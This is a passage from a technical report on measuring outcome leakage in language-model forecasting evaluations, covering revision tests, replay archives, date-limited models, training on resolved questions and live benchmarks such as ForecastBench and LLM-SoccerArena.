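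Leakage is unlikely to explain the positive scores, because the researchers chose forecasting questions that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Set-ups with more entrenchment also made worse forecasts, whereas a model that remembered the outcomes would have made better ones. Set-ups with an entrenchment score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% would give, while those with an entrenchment score of about 0.04 did worse than 0.25.

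The Martingale Score study measured how models revised their probabilities while reasoning, without new information. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* measures how models revise their forecasts after seeing news. Its test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the preceding week, and kept the title and headline of the article most similar to the comment. Six small open models each gave one forecast dated to the day of the question and a second dated to the day of the news, with the headline in the second prompt. The researchers then compared each model's revision with the change in the crowd forecast.

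The models responded too little to the news. Their revisions matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time, so part of the difficulty was turning a judgment into a number. The two larger reasoning models got the direction right less often when they were also given all the earlier news.

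Some of the mismatch may come from the answer format. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not match a crowd shift of 2 percentage points, which the scoring still counted as a move. The paper also rescales the crowd's probabilities so that 100% becomes 0.73, which makes it hard to compare the size of the models' moves with the size of the crowd's.

Akke and colleagues found the opposite fault, overreaction to new results, in all five models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemical and biological experiments in batches and saw the results after each batch. A judge model used their reasoning to estimate which ingredients they believed belonged to the best combination. The models overreacted even when the researchers disguised the task as a choice among cars, trees and animals, so that there was no chemistry to remember.

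Even without leakage, models err in different directions depending on the setting. They become more confident in their initial view when they reason without news, underreact to headlines and overreact to experimental results. An evaluator therefore can't treat zero as the normal value and attribute every departure from it to leakage. A better baseline is the same model's behaviour on questions that resolve after its training cutoff, with news presented in the same way.

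Some agents now routinely produce the necessary records. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that stops about four times per question to write down its current probability, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks, then deletes everything else it has read. They also describe an agent that maintains a probability at every tool call, and another that returns to unresolved questions as evidence arrives.

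The Brier scores of Chai and colleagues' agent generally improved from the first recorded probability to the last. On live questions this is a sign of learning, since there is no outcome to leak. In a backtest, the same improvement would be little evidence of learning, because an agent's scores would also improve if it found the answer halfway through its search. During training, a judge model penalised unsupported jumps in probability and gave the lowest possible reward to any stretch of research that contained outcome leakage. But this check depends on the judge detecting the leak in what the agent wrote.

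### When the outcome affects both forecasts

The effect of leakage on these tests follows from Zhang and Stadie's convex-pull model, in which leakage moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The derivation below is original to this report, and no experiment has yet confirmed it. It assumes that the honest forecasts are calibrated and that w is the same for every question.

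Let h₀ and h₁ be the honest forecasts before and after the news, and Y the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The outcome is the sum of three parts:

Y = h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) + (Y − h₁)

These are the starting forecast, the surprise in the news, and the surprise that remains after the news. They are uncorrelated, because an honest forecaster can't predict later surprises. If leakage affects both forecasts equally, the evaluator sees

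p₀ = h₀ + w(h₁ − h₀) + w(Y − h₁)

p₁ = h₁ + w(Y − h₁)

The first forecast already contains a fraction w of the surprise in news that the model has not read. When the news arrives, only the rest of that surprise is left to add:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − w)(h₁ − h₀)

The first forecast and the revision therefore share an ingredient, and their covariance is positive:

Cov(p₀, p₁ − p₀) = w(1 − w)E[(h₁ − h₀)²]

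Here E means the average over questions. In the earlier example, every honest forecast starts at 50% and moves to 70% or 30%. If w is 0.3, the first forecast is 65% for events that will happen and 35% for events that won't. News usually points towards the actual outcome, so the forecasts at 65% rise to 70.6% on average, and those at 35% fall to 29.4%. The slope is 0.112 ÷ 0.30, or 0.37. Anyone using the Martingale Score would take this for strong entrenchment.

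The movement test leads to the same conclusion. Expected movement is 0.0196, but uncertainty falls by 0.0364, so the model's probabilities appear to move too little to account for the drop in uncertainty.

A slope of 0.37 is unusually steep because all the honest forecasts in the example start at the same point. If half of them started at 30% and half at 70%, with equally strong news, the slope would be 0.14. An evaluator would need about 120 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that slope, assuming that nothing else disturbed the forecasts. The example's w is plausible, at least for outcomes with some coverage. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment with planted outcomes, the fitted weight was 0.24 after one document and 0.42 after 64 copies.

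Random variation in the answers can hide this pattern. Suppose a model happens to answer 5 points too high before the news. Its next answer will probably be lower, even if the news changes nothing, so noise makes high forecasts fall and low ones rise. In the example with w = 0.3, noise with a standard deviation of about 9 points would cancel the slope.

Akke and colleagues identified this bias in both tests and checked it on 300 simulated series from a perfectly rational forecaster. With realistic noise added, the slope was −0.035, so the forecaster appeared to overreact. Their correction replaces the noisy starting point with the forecast from one step earlier, and brought the slope to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. With only two forecasts per question, an evaluator could make a similar correction by asking for the first forecast twice, in separate chats, then using one answer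 to calculate the revision and the other to predict it. This works only if the noise is independent between the two chats.

### When the outcome arrives with the news

In the budget example, the more worrying case is the one in which the first forecast of 30% was honest and leakage affected only the second, through recall prompted by the news or through a search result. The revision is then

p₁ − p₀ = (h₁ − h₀) + w(Y − h₁)

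Neither part is predictable from h₀, so the slope is zero. The forecast moves further than it should, but uncertainty falls by the same amount, so the movement test detects nothing either. Both tests check for misuse of information, and neither can show whether the information should have been available.

This is how the three cases compare for honest forecasts that start at 50% and move to 70% or 30%, with w = 0.3:

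| Quantity | No leakage | Leakage in both forecasts | Leakage only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of first forecast and revision | 0 | 0.0084 | 0 |
| Expected movement | 0.0400 | 0.0196 | 0.0589 |
| Expected fall in uncertainty | 0.0400 | 0.0364 | 0.0589 |
| Covariance of second forecast and its error | 0 | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |

The last row offers a way out. The evaluator of a backtest knows the outcome and can treat it as one more revision, from p₁ to Y. Zhang and Stadie's formula for partial memory in a single forecast, applied to the second forecast, gives

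Cov(p₁, Y − p₁) = w(1 − w)E[h₁(1 − h₁)]

When h₁ is 70% or 30%, h₁(1 − h₁) is 0.21, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.21, or 0.044. The covariance is positive because partial memory makes the second forecast look underconfident, as it does any single forecast. In the example, the second forecast is 79% or 51% for events that happened and 49% or 21% for events that didn't.

A third forecast would also help. If the leaked outcome keeps influencing the forecasts as more news arrives, the second forecast predicts the next revision, just as the first one did when leakage was present from the start. Recording four or five of an agent's probabilities may therefore reveal a leak that entered after the first forecast.

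Underreaction to news also produces an underconfident second forecast. If a model makes only half of the honest revision, the covariance in the example is 0.01 even without leakage. To distinguish underreaction from leakage, an evaluator could approximate the honest revision with the change in the crowd forecast over the same days. A model that underreacts uses only part of the news, so its remaining errors correlate with the crowd's change. Under convex pull, a model with leakage has used all the news, and its remaining errors are uncorrelated with that change.

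### Why the underconfidence is hard to see

As with single forecasts, overconfidence can hide this effect. Suppose a model gives 90% where 70% would be right and 10% where 30% would be right. Without leakage, the covariance between its forecasts and their errors is −0.08. If leakage then moves each forecast 30% of the way to the outcome, the covariance becomes −0.0035. The leaking model looks almost perfectly calibrated, and an evaluator could easily mistake the leakage for good judgment.

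The evaluator therefore has to correct the overconfidence first, using questions whose outcomes the model can't know. Zhang and Stadie do this by dividing the log-odds of every forecast by a constant, called the temperature. For Qwen3.5-35B, the best temperature was about 8, the highest value their search allowed. At that temperature, a stated 99% becomes 64%. A correction this large can easily hide a covariance of a few hundredths.

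Noise also affects the covariance. If a model's answers to different wordings of a question vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, using one wording lowers the covariance by 0.010, while averaging three lowers it by only about 0.003.

In the experiment with planted outcomes, Zhang and Stadie averaged across three wordings. After correcting for overconfidence and subtracting the clean twin's result, they found a covariance of 0.0069 on questions with planted outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.0035 to 0.0107). It was highest, at 0.0121, for outcomes planted 64 times. On questions with no planted documents, it was −0.0057, not significantly different from zero.

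So the signal exists, but it was small even with an uncontaminated twin model for comparison. An evaluator of a released model has no such twin, and the correction was too unstable to use on leading models. Zhang and Stadie also tested single forecasts rather than revisions, so the evidence for detecting a leak that arrives with the news is indirect.

The tests on revisions cannot detect complete recall either, because w(1 − w) is zero when w is 1. The model either never revises or moves straight to the right answer when the news arrives. An evaluator would have to check accuracy instead, since no honest forecaster is certain and right about hundreds of uncertain events.

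### What subtracting two forecasts removes

EvolveCast evaluates models by the difference between their forecasts before and after they see news. The paper argues that this will "largely cancel" the effects of what a model learned in training, because that knowledge is the same for both forecasts.

Under convex pull, if leakage affects both forecasts equally, the outcome drops out of the difference, but the honest revision shrinks to (1 − w)(h₁ − h₀). With w = 0.3, an honest rise of 20 points becomes 14, and with w = 0.5 it becomes 10. A model that partly remembers the outcomes would therefore appear to underreact to news, which is the pattern EvolveCast found.

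Leakage could have contributed to that result, but it is probably not the main cause. The researchers used only questions posted after October 2023, but the models' training cutoffs are undisclosed, so some outcomes may still have appeared in the training data. However, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and models of that size tend to memorize less than larger ones. Equal leakage in both forecasts would also shrink revisions without reversing them, so it can't explain why the models so often moved in the wrong direction.

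Subtraction removes none of the leakage if it enters with the news. In the budget example, all 27 points of leakage would remain in the difference between 30% and 73%. Changing the date in the prompt could have a similar effect, since models in the *ExAnte* experiments leaked more when the pretended date was closer to the event. In EvolveCast, the second forecast always has the later date, so w may be higher for that forecast.

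### Changing or withholding the news

Medical researchers test a drug against a placebo because patients may improve for reasons other than the drug. An evaluator can do something similar with news. Each version of the question goes into a fresh chat with the same as-of date, and only the news item differs:

- With the news withheld, the model forecasts as of 11 March without reading anything. Any change from the forecast for 1 March comes from the later date or from noise.
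- With irrelevant news, the model reads an item of the same length and date, perhaps about a new motorway in the same country. An honest forecast should hardly move.
- With reversed news, the model reads that the finance committee rejected the bill. An honest forecast should fall.

The table shows what convex pull predicts for the budget bill if w is 0.5:

| What the model reads | Honest forecast | Recall in every forecast | Recall set off by any news item |
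|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as of 1 March | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| Nothing, as of 11 March | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| The motorway item | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| The committee rejects the bill | 12.5% | 56% | 56% |
| The committee approves the bill | 46% | 73% | 73% |

The reversed item is the most revealing if recall depends on the news. The forecast then rises from 30% to 56% after bad news, which neither underreaction nor overreaction would produce. If recall is present from the start, the forecast falls from 65% to 56%, which is the right direction, so the evaluator sees only a weak response.

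The reversed item also allows a check on the martingale property within a single question. The forecasts after approval and rejection, weighted by the probability of each outcome, should average to the forecast before the news. With a 52% chance of approval, the forecasts of 73% and 56% average to 65%, but the first forecast was 30%. The 35-point excess is half the distance from 30% to 100%, which recovers w = 0.5. This calculation, too, is derived from convex pull and is not an established method. It misses leakage that affects all three forecasts equally, because the first forecast would then also be 65%.

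The chance of approval has to come from a source other than the tested model, which may remember how the committee voted. The model's answers also have to be consistent between chats, and Filbry and colleagues found that they often are not. Averaging over many questions would reduce this problem, because inconsistency should move the excess in either direction, while leakage should always move it towards the outcome.

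False news also creates a problem, because a model that has learned of the committee's approval from its training data may disregard a report of rejection. It might then forecast 46% based on the real vote, which was public by 11 March, and its forecast would have risen after bad news without any leakage. The real vote would not explain a forecast as high as 56%, however. Evaluators could avoid the problem by inventing evidence that training data could neither confirm nor contradict, such as a private count of how members intend to vote.

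EvolveCast comes closest to running these controls on forecasts, because it compares prompts with and without news. But the date changes along with the news, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Neither its main experiments nor their variations used irrelevant or reversed news items. He et al. leave tests with outside evidence to future work and warn that the evidence must not give the model direct access to the answer.

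Akke and colleagues describe a precedent outside forecasting, a 2025 study in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results of past experiments before showing them to a model that had to choose the next ones. The model did no worse with the shuffled results, so Gupta and colleagues concluded that it was insensitive to feedback. Another explanation, according to Akke and colleagues, is that models tend to choose experiments close to those already in the prompt, and shuffling the results leaves the list of experiments unchanged. A forecasting model might likewise raise its probability just because the news mentions the bill, whichever way the committee voted. An evaluator who finds that a forecast rises after a reversed item should therefore repeat the test on bills that failed. Those forecasts will also rise if the model reacts to the mention alone, but they will fall if it has memorized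 the outcomes.

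## How can past events be replayed without giving away the answer?

To test how a model revises its forecast for the budget bill, an evaluator has to show it what a reader could have found on 1 March, and then on 11 March. A replay does this with a stored archive, because the date filters on live search engines let later pages through. Even with an archive, the outcome can affect which questions the evaluator picks and how the search tool ranks old pages, and the model may have learned the outcome in training.

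### Hindcast, step by step

Ye and colleagues built Hindcast to replay Polymarket's prediction markets using posts from the discussion site Reddit. For the budget bill, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator takes a market that has already resolved, such as "Will the budget pass by 30 June?"
2. The evaluator picks a past date, t₀. In the main experiment, t₀ was the day before the market closed or 31 January 2026, whichever came first, because the archive ends on that day.
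3. The model searches an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums. They come from monthly snapshots, which stay the same if users later edit or delete a post.
4. The search tool checks the creation time of every document and returns only those written before t₀. The model can narrow a search but can't move the date.
5. After up to three rounds of searching, the model gives a probability. The same model also forecasts without the archive, for comparison.
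6. The evaluator scores the probability against the outcome and compares it with the market price at t₀.

The market price is a human forecast from the same moment, so it shows how much an informed person could have known. But the published results tables contain only accuracy and Brier scores, so they don't show whether any model beat the traders.

Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open-weight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues suspect that its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which only three of the nine models beat without the archive and six beat with it.

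The effect of searching the archive depended on the topic. Ye and colleagues counted the forecasts that searching corrected and subtracted those it made wrong. The difference was +16 for sports and +12 for awards, but −31 for entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved to no. Models without the archive stayed near the base rate and were usually right, but models with it found fans' excitement about the song and treated it as evidence that the song would reach number one.

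The way Hindcast chose its questions probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. Ye and colleagues had a model judge how strongly the archive supported the actual outcome in each of 3,427 resolved markets. They kept only the markets with strong support, then drew 216 of them with about as many yes as no answers. Suppose Reddit users expect the right outcome in 70 markets out of 100. If the evaluator drops the other 30, a model that copies the majority view on Reddit will be right every time. The choice of questions has leaked the outcome, even though every post is genuine and predates it. The losses on entertainment are more convincing than the gains because they appeared even though the selection favoured searching.

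### What other systems keep fixed

Bench to the Future, a series of tests from the company FutureSearch, stores web pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first edition, and *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced the second, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. FutureSearch lists 2,386 questions for the third edition, but Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page lists 1,907, so a score needs a version number beside it.

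*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) stores news articles and releases them one simulated day at a time. ForecastGym (Tao and colleagues) stores what search services returned while the questions were still open. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describe systems that filter the live web.

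| System | What stays fixed | Protection against leakage | What a newer model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Reddit posts and comments | A check of the creation time on every search | Newer markets and newer months of Reddit |
| Bench to the Future | Web pages | Research offline, on stored pages | A new edition |
| FutureSim | 7.4 million news articles | No web access, and no files from later days | New questions and articles |
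| ForecastGym | Search results, including the services' selection of pages | Recording before the outcome; the replay also hides items with later dates | A batch that opened after the model's release |
| OracleProto | Questions and rules, but not the web | A date filter, then a model that checks each result | Questions with forecast dates no earlier than its training cutoff |
| Agentic Time Machine | Questions, but not the web | A model that knows the answer and removes pages | Questions from after its training cutoff |

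A benchmark that stores old pages still needs a way to rank them. Tao and colleagues point out that Bench to the Future used live Google search to find pages in its store, so later events could influence which old pages came first. FutureSim ranks articles partly with a language model whose training ended in mid-2025, before any of FutureSim's questions resolved. ForecastGym avoids the problem by keeping the original search results, but a tested model can't run its own searches, so the benchmark is a poor test of how well the model would look for evidence.

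The resolution dates of questions also need checking. One candidate question for FutureSim asked which country a health agency would review over measles alongside the United States in April 2026. A check with GPT-5.5 indicated that a reader could have worked out the answer, Mexico, by November 2025. Goel and colleagues dropped the question and moved the resolution dates of others to the first day when public evidence settled the answer.

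Unlike the other live-web system, OracleProto gives its filter only the search result and the cutoff date, not the question or the answer. The filter can catch a date after the cutoff but may miss a clue that only matters to someone who knows the question. An audit found that 1.37% of the results still leaked after filtering. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read the maximum of 20 results for a question would have about a 24% chance of seeing at least one leak.

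The Time Machine's filter is given the answer, so it can recognise such clues. On 61 questions, it lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Leakage explains only part of that drop, because the filter also removes pages that strongly imply the answer, and its developers accept that some of those pages may be genuinely old. Removing old pages skews the remaining evidence, as deleting rewritten articles can, and here it would make a model look like a worse forecaster than it is. The developers also report that scores under the filter correlate strongly with scores on live questions. This supports using the filtered scores to rank models, but it doesn't rule out leakage that helps every model equally, since that would leave the ranking unchanged.

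*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an offline archive with screened live search. On 54 questions with a Polymarket price, its best three agents scored slightly better than the market. In ForecastGym, which uses only stored evidence, every model did worse than the market. Leaks that passed the screen could explain the better results with live search, but so could better evidence or the different questions.

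### Revisions in a replay

Hindcast was less informative about revisions than about single forecasts. When Ye and colleagues moved t₀ from a quarter of the way through each market's life to its end, the Brier score of Qwen3-8B hardly changed (0.216 and 0.215). They conclude that early posts already supplied most of the benefit. But many markets closed after the archive ended, so the later dates may have added few new posts.

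*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays past events so that models can forecast each one repeatedly. It tested 12 models on 230 Polymarket events, with at least three forecast dates per event and an archive of 18.8 million news articles. Its Brier score sums the squared errors across all possible answers and runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better. With research tools, the models' average score improved from 0.670 early in an event's life to 0.606 near its end. The market's score improved more, from 0.597 to 0.438. The models improved most between dates with a lot of new evidence, by 0.071, compared with 0.007 where there was little.

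Without tools, the models' average stayed near 0.769 throughout. This is a useful control because *ExAnte* found that models can leak more as the pretended date approaches the event. If that had happened here, the forecasts without tools should have improved too.

However, the archive can still reveal later information, because it dates an article by its publication or modification date and uses the capture date only when those are missing. An article published on 10 March but captured after an update in July could therefore appear, with the July text, in a search as of 11 March. Using the capture date for every article would prevent this, but some articles would then stay hidden for a few days after publication.

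Replays also show how much a revision depends on the model's record of its earlier forecasts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash kept notes in ForecastGym, its probability changed by an average of 4.5 points between dates. Without notes, the average change was 8.4 points, and its revisions moved in the same direction as the market only half the time. The difference between two forecasts from separate chats may therefore be mostly noise.

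Notes can also make a model's forecasts less accurate. In FutureSim, GPT-5.5 was right on 24.8% of questions after revising its forecasts day by day. When Goel and colleagues asked it each question afresh, one day before resolution, it was right on 31.2%. The fresh forecasts may have been better because there were no earlier numbers to anchor them, but the model could also focus on one question at a time.

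### What an archive leaves in the model

Even a perfect archive controls only what the model reads during the replay. If the model's training data covered a vote in June, showing it only posts from March doesn't remove the result from its weights. Replays therefore still need events from after the model's training, and any doubts about its stated training cutoff apply to them too. OracleProto relies on the stated cutoff, while ForecastGym uses the model's release date, which is safer but excludes more questions.

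An evaluator can test whether a model recalls outcomes by asking it for forecasts without giving it any evidence. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after their questions had resolved. The model scored 0.266, slightly worse than always answering 50%, so the check found no sign of recall. The check can miss outcomes that a model recalls only when it is shown a news item.

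A good score without evidence is also hard to interpret. In Forecast-Dojo, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 without tools, which is better than the 0.771 from spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. The model may have remembered some outcomes despite its stated cutoff, or it may know more about politics and sport than the other models.

### Models whose training stops at a date

The alternative is to train a model from scratch using only text from before a chosen date, so that later outcomes are absent from its training data. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. A newly trained model only continues text, so it also needs training on examples of instructions and answers. Examples written today could contain later knowledge, so the developers based each model's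 examples on documents from its own year.

Other projects use earlier cutoffs. *NoLBERT* (2025) presents a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. The start date matters as well as the end date, because words change meaning. "Running a program" once meant organising an event and later meant executing computer code. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several historical models, including Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

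Most retrodiction results for yearly models concern share prices. DatedGPT models, trained only on text from before the returns they were predicting, judged 61,000 sets of company headlines. A simulated portfolio based on their answers had an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 3.20. So a small model with no access to the outcomes could still find useful signals in the news. Models whose training data covered the outcomes gained a further 0.264 percentage points of return per standard deviation, which the paper calls a lookahead premium.

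This comparison is better controlled than one between two commercial models, because all twelve models have the same size and similar training. It still doesn't isolate memory of the outcomes. Training data that runs through 2020 covers both how a share's price moved that spring and what the pandemic did to the economy, and either could improve a model's answer.

Later text can also get into these models. *A Language Model from 1913* describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is harmless, but a modern introduction or footnote in a scanned book could enter the same way. The paper also mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had information about the president in 1936. Developers who use web text face the same wrong dates and updated pages as search engines. To check for this, DatedGPT's developers measured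 how well each model predicted text from different years, and found that its knowledge ended at its cutoff.

The main drawback of models trained only on text from before a given date is that they are weak. Training a leading model takes far more text than survives from before 1913, and few groups could afford to train one for every year. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. On tests of common sense and language comprehension, they approach Gemma-3-4B and the original LLaMA-7B, which are far behind today's leading models.

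*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) offers its date-limited models as a conservative lower bound on forecast accuracy. If such a model gives the budget bill a 40% chance and a leading model gives it 73%, the 33-point gap could come from memory, better reasoning or both. The lookahead premium for a model with 1.3 billion parameters also doesn't transfer to a leading model, which may gain more from having seen the outcomes because larger models tend to memorize more.

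### Learning from questions that have resolved

Developers also use replays to train forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-oss-120b questions about past events, with only the evidence available at an earlier date. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer received a reward that depended on what had actually happened. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

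Suppose three of the answers for the budget bill are 30%, 46% and 73%. The bill passed, so with the negative Brier score as the reward, they earn −0.49, −0.29 and −0.07, for an average of −0.28. Training therefore pushes the model towards 73%, even if 46% was the best possible forecast. On similar bills that failed, it pushes the model towards the lower numbers. If 46% of such bills pass, answering 46% earns the best average reward, so the model can learn the right probability from many outcomes, even though each one pushes it too high or too low.

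It is legitimate for the model to learn from past outcomes how much a committee vote usually matters, as a human forecaster would. After training with the Brier reward, its score on 965 questions kept out of training improved from 0.186 to 0.165.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) mainly trained the model to predict the market prices of open questions instead of their outcomes. This avoids the noise of single outcomes, and open questions have no outcome yet that could leak into training. But the model learns to imitate traders, including their mistakes.

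Masking the evidence doesn't help if the model already remembers the outcomes of its training questions. It can then earn high rewards by recalling them, and training will strengthen recall instead of forecasting. The safest training questions therefore resolve after the model's release. Forecast-Dojo followed this rule, training a Qwen3 model released in July 2025 only on events from August 2025 onwards.

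Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, were less strict. They trained Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on questions that had resolved since January 2024. Qwen3 has no published training cutoff, so some of this training may have rewarded the models for remembering answers. That could not have inflated the test scores directly, because the test questions came from May to August 2025, after the models were released.

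Questions can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues had a model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the exact answer. A second model rewrote them, and a text search removed any that still contained the answer. When the researchers skipped this step, training made the forecasting model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

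### When one question answers another

Suppose the training set includes the question "Will the ministry receive its new funding by 15 July?", with the answer yes. The test set includes a question about whether the budget bill will pass, with an as-of date of 11 March. Even though neither question contains its own answer and the evidence for both is properly masked, a model that learned in training that the ministry got the money can infer that the budget passed.

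The model has learned a fact about this budget, when it should have learned about budgets in general. A random split between training and test questions makes such leakage likely because it puts questions about the same events in both sets. A split by resolution date is better but can still fail. If the ministry question resolved on 15 July and the test question resolved in August, a test forecast dated March would still benefit from knowledge of July. Every training outcome should therefore be older than the earliest as-of date in the test.

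Forecast-Dojo comes close to this standard. Its training events began and ended between June 2025 and February 2026, and its test events between March and May 2026. Forecast-Dojo excludes events that crossed the boundary and keeps all forecast dates for an event on the same side. A Qwen3 model trained on these records improved its score on the test events from 0.924 to 0.749. Leakage between the two sets is unlikely to explain this improvement, but the model also learned to make more tool calls (3.7 per forecast, up from 1.4), so some of the improvement may come from more research rather than better judgment.

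Chandak and colleagues used several other safeguards:

- They kept at most one question per article, which limits repeated questions about one event, though two outlets may still report the same event.
- They gave the model only articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date, in case the answer was public earlier than that date suggested.
- They took test questions from different news outlets and a later period than the training questions, and did not look at the test results until the system was finished.

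Neither project measured how much leakage between questions would raise a score. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. In random order, a model can train on a later outcome before it sees an earlier question, so this result is weak evidence that such leakage helped little in their data. A direct test would train two copies of a model on equally large sets of questions, only one of which included questions related to the test events. If the copy trained on the related questions did better only on those events, the questions had leaked the events' outcomes.

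## How are predictions frozen before the outcome, and what does that leave open?

Live forecasts avoid the leakage that can remain in even a careful replay, provided the evaluator can later show when the model made each forecast and that nobody has changed it since. Live benchmarks do this by collecting forecasts centrally before a deadline. A researcher working alone can instead publish a digital fingerprint of the forecasts.

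### Three live benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, describes two kinds of question in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, while dataset questions come from templates filled with public data, such as share prices or economic statistics. In 2025, ForecastBench drew 1,000 questions for language models every two weeks, but by August 2026 a round had 500, according to *The copier line*.

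*FutureX* (Zeng et al., 2026) evaluates 25 models and agents on a benchmark of the same name, which collects questions on subjects from politics to the weather. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, which takes its events from prediction markets.

| | ForecastBench | FutureX | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 250 market and 250 dataset questions a round | 195 websites | 20 new prediction-market events a day |
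| Answer | A probability | A choice, a ranking or a number | A probability |
| When forecasts lock | Ten days after the organisers build the question set | Before the event ends | At several scheduled times before the event resolves |
| Who settles the question | The platform or data source | The source website | The prediction market |
| Latest size found | 527 forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test (August 2026) | 25 models and agents (2026) | 1,367 resolved events (October 2025) |

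Prophet Arena is the most useful of the three for studying revisions, because it collects repeated forecasts of the same event. ForecastBench collects only one forecast per market question, and FutureX doesn't collect probabilities, so neither would record a move from 30% to 73% on the budget bill. Prophet Arena also gives every model the same search results, so differences between models don't come from how well they search.

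Testing a model on questions from a live benchmark after they have resolved is a backtest, with all the usual risks. *ForeDreamer* (2026), a study of memory in forecasting agents, uses a snapshot of 1,200 questions from the live benchmark Prophet Arena that had already resolved.

### Comparing models that answered different questions

Models join a live benchmark at different times, so they rarely answer the same questions, and a plain Brier score would favor a model that got easier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains how ForecastBench adjusts for this. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from the model's. Suppose one model scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.08, and another scores 0.15 where the market scored 0.16. The adjusted scores are 0.02 and −0.01, so the second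 model did better. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from all forecasters' answers.

The adjustment isn't perfect. *The copier line* found that the average forecaster makes up about a third of the difference on questions that are hard for the market, so a model given more of these questions has an advantage.

ForecastBench then converts the result into an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* introduced this index because Brier scores are hard to communicate. For market questions, the calculation first adds back the average difficulty of all questions. This average changes as questions resolve, so the index can change even if the forecasts stay the same. ForecastBench's superforecasters, people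 with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, made all their forecasts in July 2024, but their market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the July 2026 claim that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, because the comparison sets improving systems against a human baseline frozen in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can train for them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still led individual bots in Metaculus's live tournaments.

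### What has to be fixed

A deadline fixes the forecast, but an evaluator also has to fix everything that could change its meaning. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, provide a good example. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup under rules set beforehand:

| What to fix | How LLM-SoccerArena fixed it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A registry with the provider and exact version, such as the GPT-5.5 release of 23 April 2026 |
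| Prompt | The exact text and its hash |
| Tools | Web search on or off, with a record of whether the model used it |
| Evidence | Basic match details for all; models with search found the rest themselves |
| Question wording | Home win, draw or away win after 90 minutes plus stoppage time |
| Forecast times | The start of each stage, then 24 hours and 2 hours before kickoff |
| Resolution source | The official result, added only after the forecasts were in storage |
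| Scoring rule | The sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes |
| Invalid answers | One attempt at repair |

The question wording matters because a knockout match can end in a draw after 90 minutes and still send one team through. Without a rule for which result counts, an evaluator could choose the one that favours a model. Prediction markets have had worse disputes, including one listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* over whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit.

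Models don't always search when they are allowed to. Schröder and colleagues observed a search in 84.5% of the forecasts for which search was available; for one model, the figure was 48.4%. *WorldCup Arena* (2026), another benchmark on the same tournament, adds a flag to confirm that a model searched, and 757 of its 848 stored responses have it.

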